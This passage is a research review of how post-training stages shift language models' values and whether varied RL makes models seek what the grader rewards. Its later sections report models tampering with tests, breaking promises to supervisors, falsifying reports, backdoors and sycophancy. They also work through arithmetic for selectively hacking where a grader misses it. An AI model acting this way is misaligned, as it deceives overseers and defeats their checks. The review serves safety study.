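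A *Bradley-Terry model* turns these wins into one score θ per value:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This also uses the Elo idea, but fits it to wins instead of margins. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) had already applied it to the same queries with the narrow values. Grok-4 scored 3.69 on "dramatic craft" and −3.41 on "narrative restraint", so the first should win 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap was only 1.73, which gives 85%. On queries left out of the fit, the scores predicted the winner 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but 62.4% for o4-mini, so some models have a much more consistent ranking than others.

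One of their examples shows a weakness of the scoring. A user who claimed to be helping the police with a cold case asked how to recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined, and the judge scored its response 2 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". The response therefore counted as favoring justice, though it was a refusal and shows little about how much the model values justice.

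### How Olmo's values changed

The base model ranked values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" highly. Instruction SFT, which included examples written for safety, raised values such as "trauma responsiveness". DPO then partly reversed this shift. An earlier round of SFT on written reasoning had changed the ranking less than either stage, and the final RL stage changed it least.

An independent test on harmful requests shows the same pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives these shares of unsafe answers:

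| Stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After instruction SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final model, after DPO and RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

DPO raised the rate of harmful answers, but the final model was still far safer than the base model. The value study's remark that the final model doesn't prioritize safety much therefore seems too strong. A model's ranking of values can change a good deal while harmful answers remain rare.

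The researchers suggest that RL changed little because it rewarded only answers that a program can check. That can't be a general rule, because the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7% across versions of Olmo trained with RL straight from the base model, depending on the training tasks.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula for how RL changes a trait that the reward doesn't target. The trait's average level changes by the covariance of ω and *s*, where *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of answers have the trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.08 and that of the others by 0.98. The trait's level then rises to 21.6%. If no answer has the trait, the update can't increase it. Olmo's values may not have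 changed because they had little to do with whether its answers were correct. Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the formula can explain a change after the update but can't predict it from the training data.

### The forecast, step by step

For SFT and DPO, the value study used only the dataset and the model as it was before training on it:

1. Represent each training example by a vector **d** that approximates how it pushes the model. The researchers tried three kinds. The *gradient* vector is the direction in which changing the model's activations would lower the training loss fastest. The *activation* vector is a difference between two answers: preferred minus rejected for DPO, and the dataset's answer minus the model's own for SFT. The *embedding* vector is a difference between texts as represented by a separate OpenAI model, so it doesn't depend on the model being trained.
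2. Use the sample answers from the value test to find a direction **u** for each value.
3. Project every example onto that direction and average over the *N* examples: forecast = (1/*N*) Σ **d** · **u**.
4. Rank the 265 values by their forecasts.
5. Train the model, measure how each value's score changed, and calculate the rank correlation with the forecast.

The forecast is only a ranking because the averages mean little on their own. The directions for different values may share a component that almost any dataset would match. If they do, a positive average doesn't mean that the value will rise.

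*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels from the same project, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 for Olmo's DPO stage, using activations. The later study covered more models and datasets, and most correlations were positive. Activations gave the most consistent results and did better for DPO, while text embeddings did better for SFT. But the forecasts failed for both of Olmo's SFT stages, including the one that made it much safer. The researchers think that a model's earlier answers may be a poor reference point when training changes it that much.

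The activation forecast also did better than the embedding forecast when Olmo was fine-tuned on buggy code. This training lowered some safety-related values, a mild version of emergent misalignment. The embedding forecast failed because the text looks like ordinary programming help. The activation forecast correlated moderately with the real changes, perhaps because Olmo's activations reflect something about the bugs that a general text embedding misses.

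### Averaging as a bet on frequency

Each signal contributes its frequency times its strength to an average. Suppose 950 of 1,000 preference pairs push a value up by 0.1 and the other 50 push it down by 1. The average is 0.095 − 0.05 = +0.045, so the common weak signal outweighs the rare strong one. Predicting from this average assumes that the effects of examples add up, regardless of their context and how much the model has already learned.

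The backdoor experiments show where predicting from an average fails. A few hundred documents were enough to teach a new behavior, though they would hardly affect the average. An average also can't show that a model will misbehave only when a prompt mentions fish.

Diluting the training data with unrelated examples that have no projection on any value shrinks all the averages by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that adding general-knowledge questions barely weakened the effect of political examples. But their largest dilution would have cut the average to a sixth, so the average would have predicted the size of the effect poorly.

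The researchers got similar forecasts from just 1% of each dataset and concluded that the values were spread throughout. Sampling theory explains much of the similarity. Olmo's preference data have about 260,000 pairs, and the average of a random 2,600 has a standard error of only 2% of the standard deviation across pairs. A signal found in one pair in a thousand would appear two or three times in such a sample. Olmo's values changed less when the researchers trained it on a 16,000-pair version than on the full set, so the similar forecasts don't mean that it would learn the same values from 1% of the data.

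### The refusal confound

For many values, the sample answers that favored the value most were refusals. The answers that most favored "intellectual property rights", for example, consistently turned the user down. The researchers gave each value a *refusal score*, the share of its top-rated sample answers that refuse, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of what looks like a detailed profile of a model's values may therefore reflect only how readily it refuses.

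The same problem affects the forecasts. If most of the 265 values rise and fall with refusal, they are not independent tests, and a method can achieve a high correlation by correctly predicting only whether refusal will increase or decrease. Sun and colleagues found that most of Olmo's change during DPO was a reduced tendency to refuse, and they think their method was probably detecting that.

To reduce the confound, the later study built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, with no refusals among the sample answers. Changes in values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly, so the values seem to share some broader safety factor. The forecasts sometimes matched the observed changes better than the refusal scores did. The forecasts also predicted whether refusal-related values would rise or fall, which a fixed refusal score can't do.

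Still, two axes, one from safe to unsafe and the other from emotion to logic, accounted for much of the variation among the value directions. Forecasts from the main axes alone were sometimes slightly better than forecasts from the full directions. The method therefore seems to predict movement along a few broad axes more than changes in 265 separate values.

### Direction without size

The researchers also split datasets in half according to the forecast. Training Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat made it safer than training on the full dataset, even with fewer examples. Training it on only the less safe half of HH-Helpful, a preference dataset, made it less safe than training on all of HH-Helpful. These results support averaging, because removing examples with the opposite effect should strengthen the overall effect.

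The opposing halves produced weaker and less predictable changes. The researchers take this as a sign that the strength and coherence of the data, which a ranking doesn't measure, also matter. Another possible reason is that an opposing half's average is close to zero. If a whole dataset averages +0.2 and one half averages +0.5, the other half averages only −0.1.

A better test of size compared training on the 16,000 preference pairs with training on the same pairs after the preferred and rejected answers were swapped. Swapping reverses the sign of every difference, so the two forecasts were equal in size and opposite in direction, but the actual changes were not. The swapped data made Olmo safer and changed its values more than the original data did, and the changes from the original data were harder to predict. A model's starting point evidently affects how much a given difference in the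 data changes it.

A model's starting point can even reverse the direction of the change. Training on HH-Harmless, another preference dataset, made Olmo less safe. The forecast was that Olmo would become safer, because the preferred answers in the dataset are safer than the rejected ones. But the preferred answers were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself, and comparing the two answers in each pair doesn't show this.

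The forecasts also did not predict how openly misaligned Llama models would become after training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, although the three datasets pointed in nearly the same direction and produced similar value rankings. The researchers call their results on how predictable value changes are "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple.

### Features that a preference dataset favors

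The value study cites concurrent work from Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose headline figure is much higher. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, the data used to train Olmo 3. They grouped related features from a sparse autoencoder and measured how much more often each group appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after DPO. Forecasts based on these differences explained 90% of the variation in how the groups changed overall (R² = 0.9), and 58% for particular kinds of prompt.

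A rank correlation of 0.741 corresponds to an R² of about 0.55, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Bhalla and colleagues tested the model on prompts from Dolci and used the same features for the forecast and the outcome, while the value study used new queries and a separate judge. Also, many of the features favored in Dolci are matters of style and formatting, which are probably easier to forecast than values.

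Both studies found that DPO on Dolci made models comply with more harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues traced this partly to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request framed as fiction and the rejected answer refused. When they adjusted the training reward to favor refusal in such cases, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused more harmful requests, mostly without refusing more harmless ones. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. They also found that ordinary DPO had reduced needless refusals, so some of the apparent loss of safety on a value test that relies heavily on refusals may be an improvement.

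The prompt-specific forecasts also identified groups that often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues say such groups are often too rare to change behavior noticeably, but a few clearly did. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a set of requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers included the scene and the rejected ones were refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. An overall average would miss this change because it appears only with prompts of that kind.

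### Changes that no single example shows

Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci barely changed general sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. In Olmo-3-7B, that rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. It also more than doubled when they trained a Llama-based model on Dolci, so the two studies probably disagree because they used different tests.

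None of the training examples that Blank and colleagues checked showed a model giving in to a user. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger teachers tended to give in more often, so the ratio may partly reflect a gap in general ability.

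This is an extreme case of frequency, in which a faint difference is repeated across the whole dataset. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect. The size of the change again depended on its direction. Training on just the pairs from the two Qwen models brought the rate to 35%, and swapping the labels brought it to 0.6%. The second change is smaller than the first in percentage points but more than twice as large in log-odds.

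A developer can also run the training on another model instead of analyzing the data. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. For SFT, the best predictor was the effect of the same training on the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Telling the model in a prompt to show the trait gave 0.58, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35. Results from SFT and RL on the same model correlated at only 0.42, so a trial run is most useful when it copies the training method as well as the trait. Hunter and colleagues still conclude that "generalization remains hard to predict".

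## Whether varied training makes models rely on what the grader wants

In Hunter and colleagues' trials, the effects of SFT were a poor guide to the effects of RL. RL gives a model something extra to learn from, namely the behavior of the *grader*, the program or model that scores its answers. Developers of leading models use RL in many *environments*, each a kind of task with its own grader, and a model could learn at least three kinds of rule from them:

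| Rule | Where it earns reward |
|---|---|
| A habit that suits one environment | in that environment |
| Do what the user asked | wherever the grader scores this correctly |
| Do what the grader rewards | everywhere |

Doing what the grader prefers always works in training, because the correct answer there is whichever one the grader rewards. Suppose there are 100 equally common environments and the graders are badly wrong in three of them. A habit that works in only one environment then succeeds in 1% of cases, following the user's request in 97%, and following the grader's preference in 100%. Adding environments makes each habit less useful but hardly affects the other two rules. Variety therefore favors general rules over habits, but it doesn't favor the grader over the user unless graders make mistakes. The user's request is also easier to use because it is in the prompt, while the model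 usually has to infer what the grader rewards.

*Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In the maze experiments, training on levels that separated the goal from its proxy corrected the agents because the reward was right on those levels. That remedy isn't available for reward-seeking, because when the grader and the user disagree in training, the model is rewarded for doing what the grader wants.

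### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, built a conflict test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognize a test. One model sided with users because it expected the graders to reward that choice. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore put the beliefs into the model by fine-tuning:

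1. Pick two harmless coding styles that exclude each other, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, from a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style. Write as many in which another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other style. The documents never show an AI using either style, since the model could simply imitate it.
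3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses a given style.

The measure is

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other party prefers it)

If one copy uses single quotes in 70% of its programs when the grader prefers them, and the other uses them in 40% when users prefer them, the gap is +30 points. A general tendency to use single quotes cancels out. To average over styles, the researchers used the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can hardly change.

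The documents include a second party because models otherwise assumed that different parties agree. In early trials with documents about only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a style, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

To check the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

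### Later checkpoints sided more with the grader

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined separately.

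They also used the method to study honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
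|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often when it believed the grader wanted the task finished as it had before seeing any documents, but believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behavior a great deal. The checkpoints differed in a similar way in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

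Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained with RL on coding tasks until they tampered with the tests instead of solving the problems. After this training, the average grader gap for one coding style had risen from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The gap is a difference between two copies of a model, so a gap of 86 doesn't mean that the model cheats 86% of the time.

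The test doesn't show why a model follows the grader. A model that values reward for its own sake and one that wants to avoid being retrained would both show a large gap. The gap also covers only the parties in the documents, so a model might follow some other authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, more closely than either. If the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing than the others, the gap will be too large at every checkpoint, though this wouldn't explain an increase. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorb or remember the documents better, and concluded that this doesn't explain the trend.

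A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication, compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its RL stage and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, which would fit the finding that RL changed its values less than any other stage did. But the method may also have failed, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before it worked reliably.

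The results from o3 and Redwood's reward-hacking models do not show whether more varied training increases reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much RL they received, and no comparison run had the same amount of RL in fewer environments. Redwood's models trained only on coding tasks, which suggests that a grader with an obvious weakness can increase reward-seeking without much variety in training.

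### A toy model of variety

The argument that variety matters comes from theory. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. Its expected reward in one environment is

*R* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *h*

where *p* is the probability that the model seeks reward, *s* is its average reward when it does, and *h* is its average reward when it relies on local habits instead. Each of these is a sigmoid of a hidden number, *p* = σ(*z*), *s* = σ(*x*) and *h* = σ(*y*), so it stays between 0 and 1. Following the gradient of *R* changes the hidden numbers at these rates:

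- d*z*/d*t* = *a*_z · *p*(1 − *p*) · (*s* − *h*)
- d*x*/d*t* = *a*_x · *p* · *s*(1 − *s*)
- d*y*/d*t* = *a*_y · (1 − *p*) · *h*(1 − *h*)

The constants *a* set how fast each quantity can be learned. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the habits do, and each approach improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. If reward-seeking is rare, it therefore has to become more common before the habits earn as much reward.

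The essay represents the effect of variety as transfer between environments. With *N* identical environments, if a fraction *c* of what the model learns in one carries over to each of the others, the constant *a* becomes *a*(1 + *c*(*N* − 1)). In its main case, the essay assumes that the tendency to seek reward transfers well and that local habits hardly transfer.

For a made-up example, suppose that reward-seeking always earns the full reward, habits start at 50%, and both learning constants are 1. The tendency to seek reward transfers completely (*c* = 1) and habits don't transfer at all (*c* = 0). If the model starts out seeking reward 1% of the time, then by the time its habits earn 95%, that share is

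- 1.04% with one environment
- 17% with 25 environments
- 84% with 27 environments.

If reward-seeking starts at 0.1%, it takes 259 environments to pass 50%. So when reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it needs about ten times as many environments, and a plot of the two on logarithmic scales is nearly a straight line. The same pattern appeared in the essay's simulations of environments that differ from one another, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills.

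The result depends largely on these assumptions. If reward-seeking earns no more reward than habits do and doesn't improve faster, variety gives it no advantage. One reader objected that the equations ignore the effort of reasoning about reward, which may not be worthwhile if it adds little to skills the model already has. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between environments but isn't reward-seeking. Doing what the user asked transfers too, yet the equations would have to count it as a local habit. The equations therefore explain why a general strategy might beat many narrow ones, but not why that strategy should be reward-seeking.

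### Variety at fixed compute

Each environment in the toy model gets the same amount of training no matter how many there are, so 27 environments use 27 times as much computing power as one. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it among the environments.

If a model trains for 10,000 updates in one environment, all of them can improve habits specific to that environment. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, the habits specific to each one get only 100 updates, while a strategy that transfers fully can still benefit from all 10,000.

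But in the equations above, variety only slows the habits down, without making reward-seeking spread any faster for a given amount of compute. In the made-up example, raising reward-seeking from 1% to 50% takes at least 8.6 times as much compute as raising the habits from 50% to 95% in a single environment. Starting from 0.1%, it takes at least 80 times as much, however varied the training is.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) is meant to help test arguments of this kind. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it across several RL pipelines and models. Soubki and colleagues likewise found that their covariance formula closely tracked changes in a trait in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. But even a correct formula doesn't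 show what effect variety has, because variety affects the quantities that go into the formula. To find out, researchers need to compare runs with the same compute and equally accurate graders but different numbers of environments.

### How starting tendencies grow

A strategy can also spread without earning more than its rivals, just by being more common at the start. Geodesic, a research group, shows this with a model that chooses among three actions in a single task. Training changes the score of each action in proportion to

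π · (*r* − *r̄*)

where π is the probability of the action, *r* its reward and *r̄* the current average reward. Suppose two actions both earn 1, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and the third earns nothing. The average reward is 0.3, so the updates are 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The more common action gains twice as much, which makes it more common still. Geodesic proves that under smooth training the ratio between two equally good actions keeps growing in favor of whichever started ahead.

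In another case, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds. If the model starts with 20% honest attempts and 5% hacks, the average reward is 0.21. The update for honest work is 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.12 and the update for the hack is 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.04, so honest work increases faster at first even though its reward is lower. Once nearly all attempts are honest, the average reward is about 0.8 and the hack still gets 0.2 more, so with enough further training it replaces honest work. Starting with more honest attempts than hacks only delays this change. In simulations with small batches, it didn't always cause a delay, because some runs happened to sample the hack early and then kept using it.

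The same equations apply to motives. Geodesic compared an aligned motive with a misaligned one that produces the same behavior in training but bad behavior elsewhere. Three runs with different starting mixtures had the same training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside training. In an experiment that Geodesic cites, Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) found similar dynamics in language models, though they had built the mixture of motives into those models before RL.

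This gives developers a reason to shape a model's tendencies before RL, but it doesn't let them predict the outcome of varied training, because Geodesic's model has only one task. In *Physics of RL*, variety can overcome a low starting probability of reward-seeking if reward-seeking has an advantage, but otherwise the starting probabilities matter most.

### Strategies that never come up, and graders that check the method

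The smooth equations let even an extremely rare strategy grow a little at every step, but in real RL, as in the puzzle experiments, the model learns only from its own attempts. If a model seeks reward in one attempt in a million, there is about a 90% chance that it never does so in 100,000 training attempts. Adding environments doesn't help if the total number of attempts stays the same. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about motives, arguing that exploration determines which motives the reward is ever applied to.

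Reward-seeking may no longer be that rare in capable models. On tests designed to bring it out, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader makes it easier for a model to use the grader's preference as a cue, though the model may not act on it.

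Developers can also change which strategy earns the most reward. A reply to *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* points out that an RL grader could score how the model reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, inoculation prompting can help a model with aligned motives earn nearly as much reward as a reward-seeking one, presumably because a model that has been told to exploit the grader can do so while following instructions. Redwood also regards reward-seeking as only one of a family of motives that training would favor equally, so removing the advantage these motives have over honest work matters more than targeting reward-seeking specifically.

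Suppose the grader in Geodesic's example detects hacks on 30% of tasks and scores them 0. Hacking every task then earns 0.7 on average, less than the 0.8 for honest work. But a model that can identify those tasks could work honestly on them and hack the rest, earning 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.94. Checking the method therefore protects against indiscriminate hacking, but it still favors reward-seeking in a model that can predict where the grader will miss hacks.
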